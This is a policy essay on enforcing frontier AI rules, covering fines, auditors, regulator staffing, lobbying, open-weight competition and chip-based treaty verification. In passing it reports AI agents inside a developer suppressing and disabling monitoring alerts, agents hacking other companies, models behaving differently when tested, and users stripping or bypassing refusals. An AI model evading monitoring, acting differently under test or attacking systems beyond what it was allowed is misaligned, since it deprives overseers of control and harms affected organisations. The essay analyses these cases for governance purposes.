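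The lower EU fine can give developers a reason to hide evidence. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a developer that ignores a request for information, or denies access to a model, risks a fine of at most 1% of turnover. If its documents would prove a violation that carries a 3% fine, it may be better off hiding them. This is risky, because the Commission could find other evidence and fine the developer for both. Making the maximum fines equal would remove the incentive.

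Revenue may also be the wrong benchmark for fines, because investors value frontier developers mainly for what they might earn later. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, a lead that raised the share price by 0.1% would be worth $1.5 billion to shareholders. That is more than the largest EU fine the developer in the example could face, even if the fine were certain.

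Companies are less calculating than this arithmetic implies. Many obey laws with small fines because their managers don't want to break the law, their customers' contracts require compliance, or a proven violation would help people who sue them. The state fines may therefore be enough to enforce inexpensive duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but they are much less likely to make a company hold back a profitable model.

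### Penalties that wealth does not soften

The cost of a release ban rises with a company's sales. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day. If half of that came from one model, a 19-day withdrawal like Anthropic's in June would cost the developer about $780 million in sales, close to the maximum EU fine, and the loss would start at once.

A ban's weakness is that it also hurts customers. A regulator would hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals use every day, and the developer would know this. A threat to block the developer's next model is more credible because nobody depends on that model yet.

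A company pays fines with its shareholders' money, but an executive held personally liable cannot pass on a prison sentence or a ban from running companies. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Such claims are hard to prove because the people in a large company who knew about a danger are often not the ones who made the decision.

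Financial law deals with this by making executives personally certify their companies' accounts. The heads of companies listed in the United States have had to do so since 2002, and a wilfully false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. Legislators could similarly require AI executives to certify that their company has followed its safety framework. Some executives would then prefer not to hear bad news, so the rule would work best alongside a duty, like the one in Illinois, to pass employees' concerns up to directors.

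Governments can also stop buying from a company that breaks the rules. This matters only to developers that want public contracts, and it works only if the government has another supplier. With three leading closed developers, a government could probably exclude one but would find it hard to exclude two.

California's suit also seeks the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. This ties the penalty to the gain, but on its own it does not deter a company. If the developer in the example had a one in four chance of losing its $250 million, it would still expect to keep $187.5 million, so a court would need to add a fine.

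### Who can see inside a developer?

Most of what outsiders know about dangerous behaviour inside these companies comes from the companies, whose disclosures can leave out a lot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators about three times as many losses of control as it had disclosed to the public. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A regulator that relied on those alerts might have seen nothing unusual.

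The Commission's AI Office does not have to rely on those alarms, because it can demand documents, test models and ask for source code. Christoph adds that it can negotiate. If a developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases.

The European Commission's AI Office has few people to make developers comply. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that it has more than 140 employees, of whom just over 40 work on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Christoph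 cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise these models by 2030, a long wait when developers release new models every few months.

Pay is a large part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) found that the office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading developers could easily earn seven figures. Recruitment took months, and some candidates took other jobs in the meantime. Staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers, and the office faced political pressure to balance nationalities. It has since appointed a scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, but outside experts cannot replace staff who monitor the same company every week.

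Britain has had more of the people needed to enforce an AI law than the EU has, but its own law is weaker. Its AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, roughly 90 of them technical. The institute could pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality. Transformer reports that it started with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million. However, no British law gives it a regulator's powers over developers.

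Grants can make this shortage worse. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the British institute and now runs the grant-funded Resolution. His work may do more good there, but each such move leaves government with one fewer specialist. Funders that favour regulation could pay for fellowships that train people to work for regulators, as long as none of the money came from developers.

### Whistleblowers and paid auditors

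An employee can reveal things an inspector would never think to ask about. California's SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or internal policies to silence covered employees. The AI Office has a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

SB 53's strongest protections for whistleblowers cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a risk may not be covered. Many employees also own shares that could make them rich, and those shares could lose value if a report led to a release ban.

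The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers whistleblowers awards that offset what they lose by reporting. Those whose information leads to sanctions above $1 million can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. The award from a $900 million fine would be $90 million to $270 million. A $1 million fine would not qualify, and even without the minimum, the award would be at most $300,000, which is little to someone with millions of dollars in shares. Larger fines can therefore help regulators detect violations as well as deter them.

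Auditors have less incentive to find problems when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Both the Illinois law and the White House accord let the developer pick its auditor. Rules on financial interests prevent an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but the auditor may still want to keep the developer as a customer.

Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a way to make pollution audits more accurate in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and remeasured some of the emissions to check their work. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the true figure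 was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution.

The Gujarat result is strong evidence that who pays the auditor matters, and that the problem can be fixed without finding more honest auditors. It may apply only partly to AI, because Gujarat's auditors measured smoke against a legal limit, while an AI auditor often has to decide whether a company has kept its own vague promise.

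### New York City's hiring law

The best-documented attempt to enforce an AI audit law is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have it audited every year for race and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants that they use it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. They could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. Two employers could use the same program in slightly different ways, and only one would need an audit. The study calls it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer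 needed one.

Almost all the published audits showed selection rates above the level at which American regulators usually suspect discrimination. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. Publishing a bad result might lead to a costly discrimination claim, whereas the fines for not publishing ranged from $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants had little way of detecting them.

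*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that New York City's AI hiring law failed to create an effective auditing regime. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

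If a regulator of frontier AI caught only one violation in 17, the 3% fine in the example would have an expected cost of $53 million, about a fifth of the gain from cheating. To deter the developer, the fine would have to exceed $4.25 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

Frontier developers should be easier to supervise than New York's employers, because there are few of them and a compute threshold leaves less room to argue about who is covered. But like those employers, they make some of the judgments that determine whether a duty applies, especially whether an incident is serious enough to report.

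### The first year of frontier AI enforcement

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said that the model had reached that level but that OpenAI did not appear to have applied the safeguards.

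OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not confirm an investigation.

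OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company wrote the rule, applied it and then explained what it had meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If SB 53 applied the same principle to safety frameworks, developers would have a reason to write them clearly, though some might respond by promising less.

California's suit in November relied on older laws, and other states have also used older laws. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a group of state attorneys general say OpenAI's conduct may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office,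 argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". State prosecutors are willing to act against a rich developer, but so far they have preferred laws with broader wording and more flexible remedies than SB 53.

The EU started slowly and became more active in the autumn. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.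 He describes a clear change from the previous year's cooperative approach.

A dispute over reporting followed in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act requires developers to report "serious" incidents but does not make clear how serious they must be, so OpenAI may not have violated it by not filing a report. The Commission could settle this by publishing examples of what developers must report.

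By October the AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this conduct, which took place during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission questioned both companies. Civil society groups urged European leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month.

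The Commission came close to opening a formal case within four months of gaining its powers, which is quick by its standards, but a fine could take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. Christoph argues that the early cases under that law still changed platforms' behaviour, because companies saw that the Commission would use its powers. That seems plausible for paperwork and reporting, but it is less reassuring for AI systems, since a developer might release several generations of models before a case ended.

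### What Volkswagen and Boeing knew

Regulators in older industries have also had to supervise companies that understood their products far better than any official. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Regulators approved the cars year after year, although on the road some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

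The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit that relies heavily on foundation grants, uncovered Volkswagen's emissions fraud by paying researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on real roads. They published the discrepancy between road and laboratory results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and confessed only in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models.

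Outside researchers could find the discrepancy because anyone can rent a car. Only a regulator could make Volkswagen explain it, and the company did so only after a year of questions, when its next models were under threat. The affair cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, and courts in the United States and Germany sent several managers and engineers to prison. The risk of such penalties did not prevent the fraud, presumably because the people involved thought nobody would find out.

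Rost notes that recent AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so regulators who rely on test results also need evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. It later made the software more powerful, and important FAA officials did not know. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, which crashed and killed 346 people.

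Some Boeing employees worked on behalf of the FAA. They knew the aircraft better than government inspectors could, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had put some of them under pressure. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

The FAA had a practical reason for delegating. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. AI regulators can't yet make that argument, because about 150 specialists could review both public and internal models from five developers, by the rough estimate given earlier. Governments that let AI companies certify themselves would give up independence to save very little money.

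Boeing's penalties also show that a ban can cost a company far more than a fine. Boeing paid a criminal fine of $244 million in a 2021 settlement, plus compensation. Regulators had grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which cost the company around $20 billion, roughly 80 times the fine.

### Lobbying and elections

A developer can also try to stop a rule from passing, which is often cheaper than obeying it. If a rule would cost the developer in the example $250 million a year for five years, spending $30 million against it would pay off if it raised the chance of defeat by more than 2.4 percentage points. Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, about 0.01% of its revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million.

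Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns), announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes state AI laws and wants a light national one instead. Meta put about $65 million into its own groups for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

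These sums cover different races and periods, so they don't give a full account of the campaign. But industry critics of regulation started with much more money, and one of the largest donors on the other side was an AI company.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Such spending can also influence legislators who are not on the ballot, because they see that sponsoring a safety bill might make them targets too. It can backfire if voters resent it, especially since most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast.

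The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. This should help the federal proposals, whose sponsors are mostly Democrats, but the main obstacles remain. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Leading the Future also set up separate groups to support candidates in each party, so a Democratic victory was not necessarily a defeat for the industry.

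The clearest sign of the industry's influence may be the requirements that have disappeared from bills. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan includes that requirement.

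CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. Illinois did pass an audit requirement, however. Lobbying may explain the pattern, but legislators may also have decided that there were too few competent evaluators.

### Capture from both directions

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks safety rules themselves are a form of regulatory capture. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He made the same charge against Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan, according to Axios.

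There is a serious argument that regulation can favor the richest developers. Safety frameworks, audits and lawyers have large fixed costs. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $30 billion, but 10% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. An established company might gladly pay that much to burden a competitor. It also has staff who can help officials write the rules, and may suggest requirements that it already meets.

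The $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws addresses much of this criticism. For a company at the threshold, the same $10 million would be 2% of revenue, which is a real burden but probably not enough to keep it out of a business where training a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Other critics make the opposite charge, that industry money weakens the rules. They can point to the evaluation duties that were dropped in New York and California, and to the weak draft bill Anthropic circulated in October.

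Both charges can be true of the same law. A statute that copies what the leading companies already do requires them to change almost nothing and gives the public little extra protection, but it still adds paperwork for companies trying to catch up. The CSIS finding fits this pattern, which is a reason to judge a rule by what it makes the largest developers change. A company's support for a specific duty that would delay its own best model is better evidence of its motives than its support for regulation in general.

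Capture can also happen inside an agency without bribery. An official who hopes for a seven-figure job at a developer may avoid making enemies there. The usual remedy is to bar officials, for a period after they leave government, from working for companies they supervised. In AI, this would help protect decisions from that influence but make recruitment even harder, so governments would probably have to pay specialists more.

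### Building a regulator that can resist

Publishing decisions is the easiest way to guard against favours, but the administration's secret framework for reviewing models lacks this protection. A regulator should publish its reasons for closing an investigation or settling a case, as well as for blocking a model. Christoph argues that the Commission's power to accept binding promises could be effective if the Commission uses it early and openly, but that companies would take vague assurances as a sign that the regulator wants to avoid a fight.

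A regulator also needs money that neither a hostile legislature nor a single company can take away. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on five developers that each take in $30 billion a year would raise $150 million annually, enough to pay 200 specialists $500,000 each and leave $50 million for computing and other costs. The law should fix the rate and prevent developers from choosing among regulators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision got 12 to 15% of its income from one bank, Washington Mutual, and supervised it leniently until it failed.

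The regulator could assign auditors, pay them from the levy and recheck a sample of their work, as in Gujarat. Rotating auditors regularly would also help, as American law requires for the lead partner on a listed company's audit, who must change every five years. But there may not yet be enough qualified AI auditors to rotate often, and a new team would need months to learn a developer's systems. Training auditors is a good use for grants, because a foundation can fund it before any law creates demand for auditors.

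Resident examiners would most directly address the information gap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years so they don't grow too close to the staff. Bank supervisors also keep teams at the largest banks. An examiner with access to a developer's logs might have noticed the agents' message boards at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Placing ten examiners at each of five developers would require only 50 people, though they would need strict security rules because they would know valuable secrets.

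Regulators with access to a company may still fail to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings about its weaknesses, around three times the usual number for similar banks. They had seen much of the danger but had not forced the bank to fix it in time. An AI law could set a deadline for each serious finding and automatically bar any developer that misses it from giving its agents more computing power or wider access. Developers would then have a reason to fix problems quickly, and examiners would not need unusual courage to confront some of the world's richest companies.

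## Would national rules only move the risk abroad?

National rules would probably not drive frontier developers abroad, but they cannot stop foreign developers from publishing powerful models that anyone can download. Critics of regulation often treat three separate claims as one: that developers would relocate, that investors would build elsewhere, and that foreign developers would catch up. There is good reason to doubt that developers would relocate, and there is little direct evidence on investment. The concern about foreign developers catching up is real, because the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones.

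### Would developers leave?

Moving abroad frees a developer from a law only if the law depends on where the developer is based. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are. An American developer that moved to Singapore would have the same duties under the Act as before.

To escape the EU's rules, a developer would have to give up its European customers. Suppose it has $30 billion in annual revenue and earns 20% of it in the EU. Leaving would cost it $6 billion a year in sales, so it would probably stay even if compliance cost $250 million. It would have much less reason to stay in a market that supplied 0.5% of its revenue, or $150 million. Companies sometimes keep products out of a market without relocating. When Meta released its Llama 4 open-weight models in 2025, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU, but Meta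 did not move.

Market access is a weaker tool for enforcing rules on training and internal use, because a developer could do both abroad and sell the finished model at home. A legislature could respond by allowing the sale only if the developer had tested the model before using it internally, even if that use was abroad. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a factory could not simply move to one of those countries and keep its customers.

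Moving also takes time. The largest data centres take about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A company that left to avoid a 90-day wait could lose far more than 90 days unless it found enough computing power already running abroad. Most AI computing power is in the United States. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone there and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A developer could move its headquarters and keep renting American machines, but American law would still apply to them.

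Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all kept their headquarters in California since SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence that regulation doesn't drive developers abroad, because the law costs them little. Nobody knows what they would do under strict licensing rules.

### Would investment go elsewhere?

Investment can shift abroad without any company moving, because developers are always choosing where to build next. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that growth rate were steady, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold would be less than a year old. A change in where companies build could therefore greatly change where AI computing power is located within two years.

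It is less clear that safety rules would move computing abroad. SB 53 applies to a developer whether it trains its models in Texas or Norway, so it gives nobody a reason to build a data centre in one rather than the other. Electricity, permits and access to chips probably matter more. The large American share of computing capacity doesn't settle the question. Much of that capacity arrived as the Californian and European rules were coming into force, but companies had chosen the sites earlier. A rule that limited the computing at each site would be a stronger reason to build abroad.

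Export controls show that governments can influence where chips go. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, which is one reason for China's small share. But some chips still get past the controls. Trade data described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, or 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

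### How close are foreign developers?

Raschka measures the gap between closed and open-weight models by counting the days from when a public closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open-weight model with an equal score came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The size of the gap therefore depends on the date it is measured. Epoch AI gives an average gap of four months since January on its own index of general ability.

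The gap in cybersecurity is larger. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in October, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

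These figures may understate closed models' lead. Developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones. Closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. However, Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, though trends fitted to a few years of data are a poor basis for a forecast.

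### What would a 60- to 90-day delay cost?

The table shows how much of the lead would remain if a rule delayed American models once, by the 60 to 90 days Amodei has proposed, while foreign developers carried on as before.

| Measure of the lead | Lead without the rule | After a 60-day delay | After a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, when Kimi's weights came out | 64 days | 4 days | Kimi ahead by 26 days |
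| General ability, on 3 December | 93 days | 33 days | 3 days |
| General ability, average since January | About 120 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Cybersecurity, in October | About 180 to 210 days | 120 to 150 days | 90 to 120 days |

A single delay could use up most of the lead in general ability but would leave a good part of the lead in cybersecurity. But Amodei's wait would apply to each much stronger model, so the losses could add up. Two 60-day waits would eliminate a 93-day lead.

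The table probably overstates the loss, because foreign developers do not work independently of the leaders. Some use distillation, training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains why Moonshot's earlier model was so far behind at exploiting software flaws. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for its rivals' models, so if a 90-day delay in America held back Chinese models by 45 days, the lead would shrink by only 45 days. A rule that delayed only public release would also leave intact the American developers' lead in unreleased models.

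China's shortage of computing power may matter more in the long run. Nathan Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that China is not certain to catch up, and that the outcome depends largely on which companies earn enough to keep investing.

A delay at home can shorten the time defenders have to prepare, even though it doesn't make Moonshot publish its next model any sooner. Suppose an American model could find a new kind of software flaw on 1 March, and an open-weight model could do so on 1 July. Defenders who could use the American model at once would have 122 days to fix their software. If a 90-day rule kept the model from them until 30 May, they would have 32 days. Giving vetted defenders early access would avoid this loss.

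People who mainly fear that China will reach AGI first have a stronger objection. If AI systems start to speed up their own development, a developer that falls a month behind might never catch up. This is a good reason to keep regulatory delays short while no agreement covers China. But a lead protects people from the leader's own mistakes only if the leader uses some of the extra time to work on safety, and the companies have found this hard to do voluntarily.

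### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also often remove safeguards by reversing the training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Sometimes a user can get past refusals without changing the model, as AISI's testers did with DeepSeek's V4-Pro by repeating refused hacking requests a few times.

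Z.ai acknowledged in August that it would be unable to control how people used GLM-5.3 once it published the model's weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 then used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

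Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone outside, and safety researchers can study its internal workings. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, it used the earlier GLM-5.2 because safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests.

Forbidding American developers to publish model weights would achieve little at present, because anyone who could not get Amazon's Ergo could download the more capable Kimi. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. A government can also regulate the cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers, which would make misuse harder for people without their own hardware. But this wouldn't stop a criminal from running a downloaded copy at home. The only dependable time to check an open-weight model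 is before publication, and for most of the best ones only China's government has the authority to require this.

### What does China require?

China already makes developers pass a review before they launch some AI services, but it mainly covers content. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. An accompanying standard lists 31 risks to test for, including political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated content. The regulator can order a company to suspend its service.

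China's interim measures on generative AI are stricter than the American state laws in one respect, because they require approval. But they don't cover models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, such as those it uses only internally. An official Chinese safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is only guidance.

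Tests of Chinese models suggest that the rules do little about such dangers. The American and British institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block hacking, according to The Decoder. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped develop cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models.

Chinese developers face regulation, but it gives other countries little protection. China could change this without creating a new institution, because its regulator could add tests for dangerous abilities to the review it already runs. It has some reason to do so, since a criminal could use a Chinese model to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one.

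### How could states enforce an agreement?

An international agreement could cover both countries, but each would want proof that the other was complying. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing power large enough to break an agreement must be under inspection. It divides enforcement into three tasks.

States must first stop anyone from acquiring chips outside the system. This is feasible because very few companies can make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to an approved data centre, and in the worst case states could halt production.

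States must also find the chips that already exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

Finally, states must ensure that nobody uses an inspected data centre for forbidden work. Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, and install cameras that reveal tampering. They could also rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match, and cut the power if they still had doubts.

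Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold, or equivalent size, at which a measure stops working. This point matters most for finding hidden sites. The table lists each site's size as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The last column is based on an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip.

| Size of site, in H100 chips | What gives it away | Training operations in 100 days |
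|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large power use and cooling equipment; hard to hide, but not impossible | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers that look odd on so small a building | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 100 | Almost nothing; it fits in a 12-metre container | 3.5 × 10^23 |

Sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips are much harder to detect. That figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, which found every site drawing more than 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state trying to hide a site could probably conceal one with more than 10,000 chips. Some treaty proposals call for much finer monitoring than this allows, including one that would cover groups of as few as 16 chips.

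The analysis covers only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's inspections or what would happen to a country that cheated. Arms control offers a partial answer to the first question. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. If a country cheated, the other members could cut off its supply of chips.

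### Why thresholds wear out

As training becomes more efficient, developers will eventually be able to train a dangerous model at a site too small to find. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^27 operations, the limit in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review. Such a run would need about 290,000 H100 chips for 100 days, which would be very hard to hide. The next table shows how soon a developer could get the same result with 10,000 chips running for 100 days.

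| Yearly fall in the training computing needed | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.1 years |
| 16-fold | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 10 months |

The slowest rate is close to three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which range from about 3-fold to 4-fold a year. The others come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which gets 60-fold by weighting some levels of ability more heavily and 16-fold by taking the median. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt, looks at the model that reached each level with the least compute. That is the relevant measure for someone trying to catch up, though some of those models may have needed little compute because they learned from better ones.

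Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give a better-known estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the price of running a finished model rather than training one, and it also depends on cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so a treaty inspector could not use it to work out how small a secret training site could be. It does show how quickly misuse might become affordable. If the cost of the Firefox attacks fell at the same rate, $1,000 would become $77 after one year and $6 after two. But Roodman and Bye studied mathematics, science and games, so the rate for hacking may differ.

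Low running costs also make it easier to compensate for a smaller training run by using more computing power when the model runs. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26 this way. Ansari concludes that thresholds are a useful first screen but not enough on their own. Ansari also rates 20 ways to govern models while they run, and finds none adequate against a capable state.

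States could lower the threshold every year, but they would then have to inspect more sites, and the threshold would sooner cover sites they cannot find. An agreement based on chips therefore gives states more time, perhaps one to three years at the rates above, and works better if it starts early. If the world's stock of AI chips also grows about 2.5-fold a year, inspectors who start a year later will have to account for about 2.5 times as much existing computing power.

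### Where diplomacy stands

No binding agreement of this kind is close. On 9 November 2026, leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Four nonprofits and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, also signed. The Call remains open to new signers.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised ways to shut their models down. The Call also provides for shared alerts about serious incidents and for outside testing "where appropriate", but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA complained that it is too weak. The more serious weakness is that the United States, China, Google, Meta and Moonshot did not sign. The Call is another voluntary commitment, and it doesn't apply to the developers of the best open-weight models.

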